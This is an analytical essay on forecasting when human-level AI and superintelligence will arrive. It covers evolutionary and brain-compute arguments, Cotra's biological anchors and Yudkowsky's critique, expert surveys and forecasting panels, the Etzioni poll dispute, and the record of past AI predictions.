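Complex learning and tool use evolved several times on Earth, which we wouldn't expect if they required extraordinary luck. So if evolution needed such luck anywhere, it probably wasn't in getting from simple nervous systems to something like a crow.

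Several gaps remain:

- The brains of octopuses and crows may work in ways that don't scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can't grow into a general one.
- All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Neurons may have evolved only once, so they could have been the lucky part.
- No other lineage has reached the human level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and humans have outlasted every other hominid.

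Timing helps with the last gap. Suppose that intelligence required *n* very unlikely steps, in order, each with a small and constant chance per year. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed at some point in a habitable period *T*, the fraction that have succeeded by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion without us. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about a fifth of the planets where it evolved would have finished as early as Earth did. If it took a hundred, only about one in three billion would have. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think the number of hard steps was small, and that at most one of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, though that one could have been arbitrarily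 hard.

Some philosophers would reach a stronger conclusion with much less biology. They accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, since easy evolution would fill the universe with observers. Few people will want to base a forecast on this assumption, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it would make anyone who gives the slightest probability to an infinite number of observers like themselves completely certain that those observers exist.

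Even if intelligence was fairly easy for evolution, engineers can't simply run evolution again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals. A very simple simulated neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would need

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations a second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

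With other assumptions about how much detail a neuron needs, their range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the rate they cite would have reached only the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of the waste, since evolution mostly selected for things other than intelligence, such as immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

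The evolutionary argument therefore works only if engineers can find a much better way to search. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution's record should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, but stress that optimism about engineers' skill needs separate support. Systems that learn from data are the obvious candidate for a better search method, and the amount of computation they use is easier to compare with a brain's.

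### How much computing a brain does

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to work out how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, was not asking what it would take to copy one. He wanted to know how many arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform the same tasks, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

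- The mechanistic method adds up what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal about once a second or less. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to handle each one, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The functional method starts from a part of the nervous system that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
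- The limit method uses Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could pay for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more operations than that.
- The communication method looks at how much information the brain's parts can send to one another. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

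He trusts the mechanistic method most. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He warns that the science is far from settled and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is not unusual. In 2020 a single V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, ran at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith adds that the computer would also need enough memory to hold the model and enough bandwidth to move data around, and that someone would have to create the software. In machine learning, that means training a system, which takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier he mentions took about a billion times more operations to train than to classify a single picture.

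It is therefore fairer to compare an AI system's training with everything a person's brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. The table shows how the comparison changes with different estimates of the brain's speed.

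| Speed that matches a brain (FLOP/s) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in 30-year lives | Grok 4's training, in 30-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

The Grok 4 training run used more computation than a brain does in 30 years, on any estimate in the range Carlsmith finds plausible. As recently as 2012, the network that made the breakthrough in image recognition took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, about two million times less than a brain performs in 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A sceptic could say then that nobody had nearly enough computing power, but that is now hard to maintain without arguing that the brain's rate is well above Carlsmith's range.

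GPT-4 was not human-level, even though its training used about 20 lifetimes of computation by the middle estimate, so the table doesn't show that AI has caught up. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it made elementary mistakes in reasoning and couldn't be trusted with a long project. Either the estimate of 10¹⁵ is too low, or the training method wastes most of its computation, or a lifetime is the wrong thing to compare.

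The last is at least partly true, because children start with structure that evolution supplied. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify each synapse, but it could hold some very good rules for learning. So what AI is missing could be something that more chips won't provide.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, one of Carlsmith's colleagues, went further and used the brain to forecast a date. She defined her target, transformative AI, as AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 model works roughly like this:

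1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with current methods.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly the largest affordable training run grows, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more.
4. Find the year in which the affordable run is big enough.

Cotra had no direct way to measure the requirement in step 1, so she estimated it using several biological "anchors". These ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which she put at around 10⁴¹ FLOP. Between them were estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These depended on how long the system must work at a task before it learns whether it did well, which could be seconds or years. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

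According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) brought her own estimates forward to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

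Many forecasters now think the original date was too late, and Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the error mostly to step 2. Drawing on a review by John Crox, he says Cotra's figures implied that effective computing power (raw computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power that went into GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. Developers would get there in about 22 years if effective computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 if it grew 10.7-fold.

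Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, with a halving every two to three years. She said that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. By Epoch's estimate, the algorithms behind frontier models have been getting three times as efficient each year, so the computation needed halves in under eight months.

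Crox put Epoch's numbers into researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got AGI in 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting so few inputs produces a date that fits current expectations. But those expectations are also forecasts, so matching them won't be evidence that the anchors are in the right place unless AGI arrives at about that time.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

Yudkowsky rejects this whole approach in his dialogue, which he wrote in response to Cotra's report. He points out that Moravec tried something similar in 1988. Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain does 10¹³ operations a second, worked out when supercomputers would match it, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed on schedule, but human-level AI did not arrive when he predicted.

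In Yudkowsky's view, the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power but not the knowledge, and hardly anything is known about how much computing power an AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. The brain provides one data point, but it shows how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods are quite unlike an engineer's.

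Yudkowsky tests the reasoning by applying it to energy. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to set a date. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take that comparison more seriously only because they understand less about how brains and chips compute.

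The history of machine learning partly supports him. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 separate models. Its creators had no standard way to get a better answer by putting that computing power into one larger model. A forecaster who looked only at computing power in 2007 would have missed the most important fact, that researchers didn't yet know how to use much more of it.

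Cotra's defenders can answer that this has changed. Alexander notes that most progress since 2020 has come from larger computers and steadily better algorithms, as her model assumed, and that nobody has replaced the basic method. Yudkowsky had suspected that scaled-up versions of GPT-3 would get about as good as he would expect a GPT-4 to be, "but not much better". He also said that Cotra's dates were too late, because researchers would find a faster method if the existing one was going to take until 2050. Alexander thinks he was basically right about the dates, though so far for a different reason, since the existing method has been faster than Cotra expected.

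Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrower question of how well biology can predict when AGI will arrive. Cotra's anchors differed by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, so her forecast depended heavily on the weights she gave them, and one mistaken growth rate moved it by a decade or two. The model is more useful for setting a rough latest date. If a method like today's would work with some very large amount of computation, then AGI should arrive no later than the year when companies can afford that amount. But this assumes that such a method would work, which Yudkowsky doubted.

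His criticism applies equally to people who use the brain to argue for a *late* date. If the number of operations in a brain is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, so is the number of neurons.

### The best case for the objectors

Brains learn from far less data than machines do, and they run on only 20 watts. These advantages are reasons to doubt that AI is nearly finished.

A thirteen-year-old has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, on the order of 100,000 times as much language. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself in training, while someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

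Children take in more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models, has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, which is more than the text in a typical training set. That makes the gap between children and models look smaller, but children born blind also learn to talk and reason. What children inherit from evolution is probably a better explanation for how they learn from so few words, but engineers would still need a substitute for it.

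The energy gap is also large. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over thirty years. A training run the size of GPT-4's would use nearly 4 million, over 700 times as much, even if every chip ran at the theoretical best of an Nvidia H100. In practice chips fall well short of that, so the run would use more. But at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 4 million kilowatt-hours would cost about $400,000, a small part of what such a run costs.

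The cost of running the finished system matters more for whether it could compete with human workers. One estimate in the discussion of the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency* is that each copy of a brain-sized model would need about a kilowatt, making it about 100 times less efficient than a brain. At the same electricity price, that is ten cents an hour, far less than it costs to employ a person. If the estimate is anywhere near right, poor energy efficiency is a weak reason to expect that machines won't replace people.

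The data gap is the more serious of the two. Developers can partly get round it because they pay for training once and can then run as many copies as they like. A system that needs a thousand lifetimes of reading to learn law can still do legal work cheaply. This works less well where the examples don't exist. Nobody has records of a million constitutional crises or a million attempts to turn round the same failing company, and a simulation of either would be a poor guide to the real thing. People manage with a handful of cases and keep learning on the job, which most AI systems in use don't do.

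Objectors have a fair reason to expect that machines will be late to manage work of this kind. But machines need a better way of learning, and researchers could discover one without mapping a brain. The existence argument applies here too, since brains prove that learning from so little is possible, though as with flight, that doesn't show when engineers will achieve it.

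## What surveys and forecasting panels say about the date

People who say that superintelligence is decades away often add that most experts agree with them. Surveys can test this claim of agreement because they show how much informed opinion varies and whether it has changed. They can't establish the date, since respondents are guessing about something that has never happened. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers, though experts in their field, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

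### Who answered, and about which machine

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They sent a short questionnaire to 549 people: participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied, including 29 of the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier target than HLMI.

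AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016. It contacts everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. It used two conferences at first and has used six venues since 2023. Respondents have to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what machines could do rather than what people would adopt. They also have to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates don't account for a world war or a treaty that stops development.

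AI Impacts published its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but it had asked the questions in December 2024, so the opinions were nearly two years old when they appeared. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, of whom 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

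The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and regularly asks the same people new questions. The panel started in 2025 with about 340 experts, more than half of them economists or policy specialists, and 60 superforecasters, who have proven records in scored tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers their answers about AGI from April and May 2026. Metaculus is a website that lets anyone enter a forecast and publishes a combined forecast.

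The rows marked as history in the table show what people believed at the time.

| Survey and date of answers | Who answered | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (history) | 170 people from four groups | Machines that do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050, depending on the group |
| AI Impacts, 2016 (history) | 352 published researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
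| AI Impacts, 2022 (history) | 738 published researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (history) | 2,778 published researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Panel of about 340 at its launch | AGI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
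| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Panel of 60 at its launch | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 users | "First general AI system", which passes four tests | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 users | "Weakly general AI", which passes four easier tests | August 2028 |

Metaculus will count a machine as the first general AI system once it can do well on exam questions and programming problems, assemble a model car, and pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours calls this definition both too strict and too loose. It says robotics is lagging, so the model car requirement could delay the date until long after AI can do remote office work. But none of the tests covers long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass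 them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their predicted dates earlier.

Definitions don't explain every difference in the table. LEAP's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents, even though LEAP's definition mostly leaves out the physical work that HLMI includes and its experts answered more than a year later. LEAP's higher standard of skill and different mix of people may each explain part of the gap.

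Changes within the AI Impacts series are easier to interpret, because the researchers have kept the wording almost the same. The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. (AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) puts it at 2059 instead of 2060.) It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next round. In 2016 respondents thought an even chance of HLMI was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away.

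### How the wording moves the date

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a question about HLMI, which concerns tasks, or one about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same views. But the 1,714 answers about tasks implied an even chance by 2047, while the 774 answers about occupations implied an even chance by 2116.

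An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions, but the researchers as a group can't be right about both dates. The dates were also far apart in years other than 2023: 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, and 56 at the end of 2024, when the forecast for full automation was 2098.

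Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The people asked about full automation first had to say when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

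A sceptic could reasonably argue that 2116 is the better answer, because people gave it after thinking about real jobs. But people who have just picked the job hardest to automate probably have an unusually late date in mind, and the surveys can't show whether the exercise corrected a bias or created one.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057.

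The date also depends on the researchers' calculations. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. If someone says that HLMI is 10% likely within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40, the year in which their curve reaches 50% depends on how the curve is extended past their last answer. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists a median of 100 years for an even chance of full automation, while the combined curve gives 120.

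Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents think HLMI is 90% likely by 2040 and the other half think it is 10% likely, the average curve reaches 50% in 2040, though no respondent thinks the probability is near 50%.

LEAP has also had trouble with wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question about what other panellists would say. A forecaster might be 70% sure that progress will be slow and expect everyone to agree afterwards on whether it was. If asked what share of the panel will eventually choose "slow", she might answer 70%, which is her average expectation, or close to 100%, which is the result she thinks most likely. A reader who takes her answer as her probability of slow progress could therefore be badly wrong.

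Rephrasing the question can move the date for HLMI by 17 years, so the differences between 2042, 2047 and 2050 are too small to mean much. Most respondents evidently had not worked out a date, since someone who had would give roughly the same one however a researcher phrased the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that only 10.3% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. She says the answers are rough estimates and that there is little reason to consider them highly reliable. The shift since 2022 is better evidence than the dates themselves, because a bias in the wording should affect every round in a similar way.

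Critics of the surveys more often complain about who chooses to answer. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and people who worry about AI might be more eager to take part. Grace replies that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. She found some bias, but part of it would make the reported date too late. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expect HLMI sooner than others do, and they were only 84% as likely to respond. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, since these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names.

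People who expect AI to succeed may be more likely to become AI researchers, so a survey of researchers could be biased even if everyone responded. But people outside a field have biases too, and they usually know less about it.

### Whether current methods are enough

Sceptics often cite a survey that asked about methods instead of dates. For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. 76% of them thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

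This is good evidence that most academic researchers did not believe larger models alone would be enough. It is much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because researchers can invent new methods. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first "reasoning" model only six months before the report came out. It had trained the model by trial and error to work through problems step by step, which some people would have counted as more scaling and others as a new idea.

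Some researchers who think AGI will require a fundamental breakthrough still don't think it is far off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a small October 2026 poll in which Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Of these, 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have given both answers.

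In a news outlet's poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed and only 3.9% said nobody could ever build it. They all used the same definition, so the 22.3% figure shows how little agreement there is on the word "AGI". The poll can't establish what the whole field thinks.

### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, used a poll to argue that experts were not worried about superintelligence (*No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, MIT Technology Review). He was responding to alarming headlines, which he blamed largely on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from the Müller and Bostrom survey, whose respondents included conference-goers in Thessaloniki and members of a Greek association.

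Etzioni wanted to hear from more eminent researchers, so he had the AAAI send one question to its fellows, whom the society elects for significant and sustained contributions to the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a rate of 41%:

- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
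- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
- Never: 25%

Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. One fellow commented that AI researchers were competing with millions of years of evolution of the human brain, which is close to the replication objection.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They made several points:

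- Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether they thought superintelligence was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.
- Russell was himself a fellow and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reading therefore counted him among the experts who weren't worried, although he was one of the best-known people warning about the risk.
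- The two surveys did not conflict. About half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already put an even chance of merely human-level AI more than 25 years off, so most people would naturally say the same about superintelligence.
- Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. He wrote that the book made no claim that a breakthrough was near, and he thought the dates in his own survey left too little room for late arrival.

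They also said Etzioni could have used the same figures to support a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre Bostrom directed, reported that Etzioni replied constructively and apologised, and that the magazine's editors added his response to the end of the article.

Dafoe and Russell were right that an answer about timing can't replace an answer about risk. Etzioni also fairly criticized Müller and Bostrom's sample, which was small and oddly assembled. His poll does support the impossibility claim, since a quarter of the distinguished fellows who answered chose "never". It is hard to judge how strongly, because he did not let the fellows express uncertainty. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of ever arriving would probably have chosen "never", as would one who thought it logically impossible.

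Etzioni's 25-year horizon ends in 2041. AI Impacts' latest respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, so 2041 no longer marks the limit of the foreseeable for them. In the Cybernews poll, only 12.7% of researchers thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years. These researchers were a different and less select group than the AAAI's fellows, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how far opinion has moved.

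### What a median of 2050 leaves open

A forecaster whose median is 2050 gives a 50% chance to the years before it. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. Even the respondents who were asked about occupations, and whose median was 2116, gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey spread their answers just as widely, giving a 10% chance by 2022 and a 90% chance only by 2075.

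LEAP's median of 2050 needs one more step, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, or more exactly the chance that most panellists would agree by then that AGI existed. Someone who gave both of these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

That person's overall median would be somewhat later than 2050, in the year when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A sceptic can fairly say that the typical LEAP expert considers AGI by 2050 less likely than not, but a 40% chance is far too high to support the claim that nothing will happen before then.

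Thirty-three superforecasters in a 2022 tournament were some of the most cautious forecasters anyone has surveyed on the subject, but they still gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, on Metaculus's definition. 80,000 Hours notes that they answered before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their forecasts.

The panels also give little support to the view that AGI is very near. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that heads of AI companies have warned about. They attributed roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. Quoting a single date as "what the experts think" leaves out both. The experts may also share an error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t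 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most of their shorter-range forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress.

Most of these dates are for machines that match people, not for superintelligence. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents estimated how soon machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions, assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already existed. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Respondents were divided on the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About 53% gave the argument at least about an even chance of being right.

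The median answers give a rough minimum for the probability of superintelligence. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 60% chance of leading to vastly better machines within thirty years, the chance of such machines by 2077 is at least 30%, assuming the time between the two doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. However, AI Impacts counted a machine as vastly better if it was vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. That includes a machine that did every job only slightly better than people at a thousandth of the cost, which would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

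## How past predictions about AI turned out

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics remember the forecasts that were too early, while their opponents remember experts who called something impossible shortly before it happened. These stories are mostly true, but people repeat them because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to how often forecasters err in each direction. Forecasts scored since 2022 are a better guide.

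### Dates that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which is close to what AI Impacts now calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When that deadline passed in 1985, no machine could reliably tell a dog from a cat in a photograph.

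In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined whether Simon was typical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Predictions that had already failed clustered in that range just as newer ones did, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before the end of their own lives.

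Sceptics often sum this up by saying that AI is always twenty years away, but a forecast that never changes can be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing new, will always give a median of twenty years. Even if that person had been right about the odds, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of sixty years passing without AI. The clustering of predictions around twenty years does suggest that the predictors had no real information about how close AI was. That is a reason to ignore their dates, but it doesn't make a late date more likely than an early one.

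The sample is also skewed toward earlier dates, because someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to publish a date. The most recent predictions in the collection could still come true, since twenty-five years from 2012 is 2037.

### Doubts that aged badly

Hubert Dreyfus wrote in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. Two years later he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus fairly objected that he had only described the programs of the day, though people often call this a failed prediction. He thought that good players see what matters on the board without counting out moves, and he wrongly doubted that a machine could get far by counting. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

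Scott Alexander has collected a more recent series of wrong predictions by Steven Pinker. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that language models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 managed it the next year. Pinker had expressed similar doubts in 2019, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander was choosing his opponent's worst moments, but three wrong predictions on one subject are still informative about Pinker's method of treating a current failure as a sign of a lasting limit.

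The best-known essay on such errors is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It opens with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. 75% of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that no event will make responding to AGI acceptable in the same way. He expects experts to keep saying AGI is decades away, because they judge the distance by how hard the problem feels with current tools.

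Besides Wilbur Wright's mistaken forecast about flight, his examples include Enrico Fermi's doubts about nuclear energy. In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Fermi produced a chain reaction himself in 1942. That outcome is only weak evidence against his estimate, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

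Yudkowsky also describes a 2017 panel whose members were sure that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. One panellist named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models scored about 70% in early 2019 and about 90% by the end of that year, so the prediction held, but only by months.

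The essay is right that if experts would say "decades" whether AGI were five years away or fifty, their saying it is no evidence for either. But researchers' predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved much closer after ChatGPT appeared, so experts do change their forecasts in response to events, though belatedly.

Writers on AI risk, including Stuart Russell, often tell the story of Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilard. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* in London. By his own account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day or so, while waiting to cross a street.

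Szilard had only an idea the day after Rutherford dismissed atomic energy, though the short version of the story says he had invented a way to produce it by then. He didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years trying the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938, and Fermi's reactor came four years later. Rutherford was talking about firing particles such as protons at atoms, which he called a poor and inefficient way to get energy. He was right about that method but wrong to generalise from it to every method.

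It is easy to find examples of experts being too optimistic as well. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and nobody has built a fusion power station yet. Nobody kept a full record of confident denials and confident promises, so examples like these can't show which fail more often. The Rutherford and Fermi examples do show that a technology can be near even when eminent scientists think it is remote.

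### Forecasts that researchers scored

Measuring errors properly requires choosing the questions before knowing the answers, and then counting every question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

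| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
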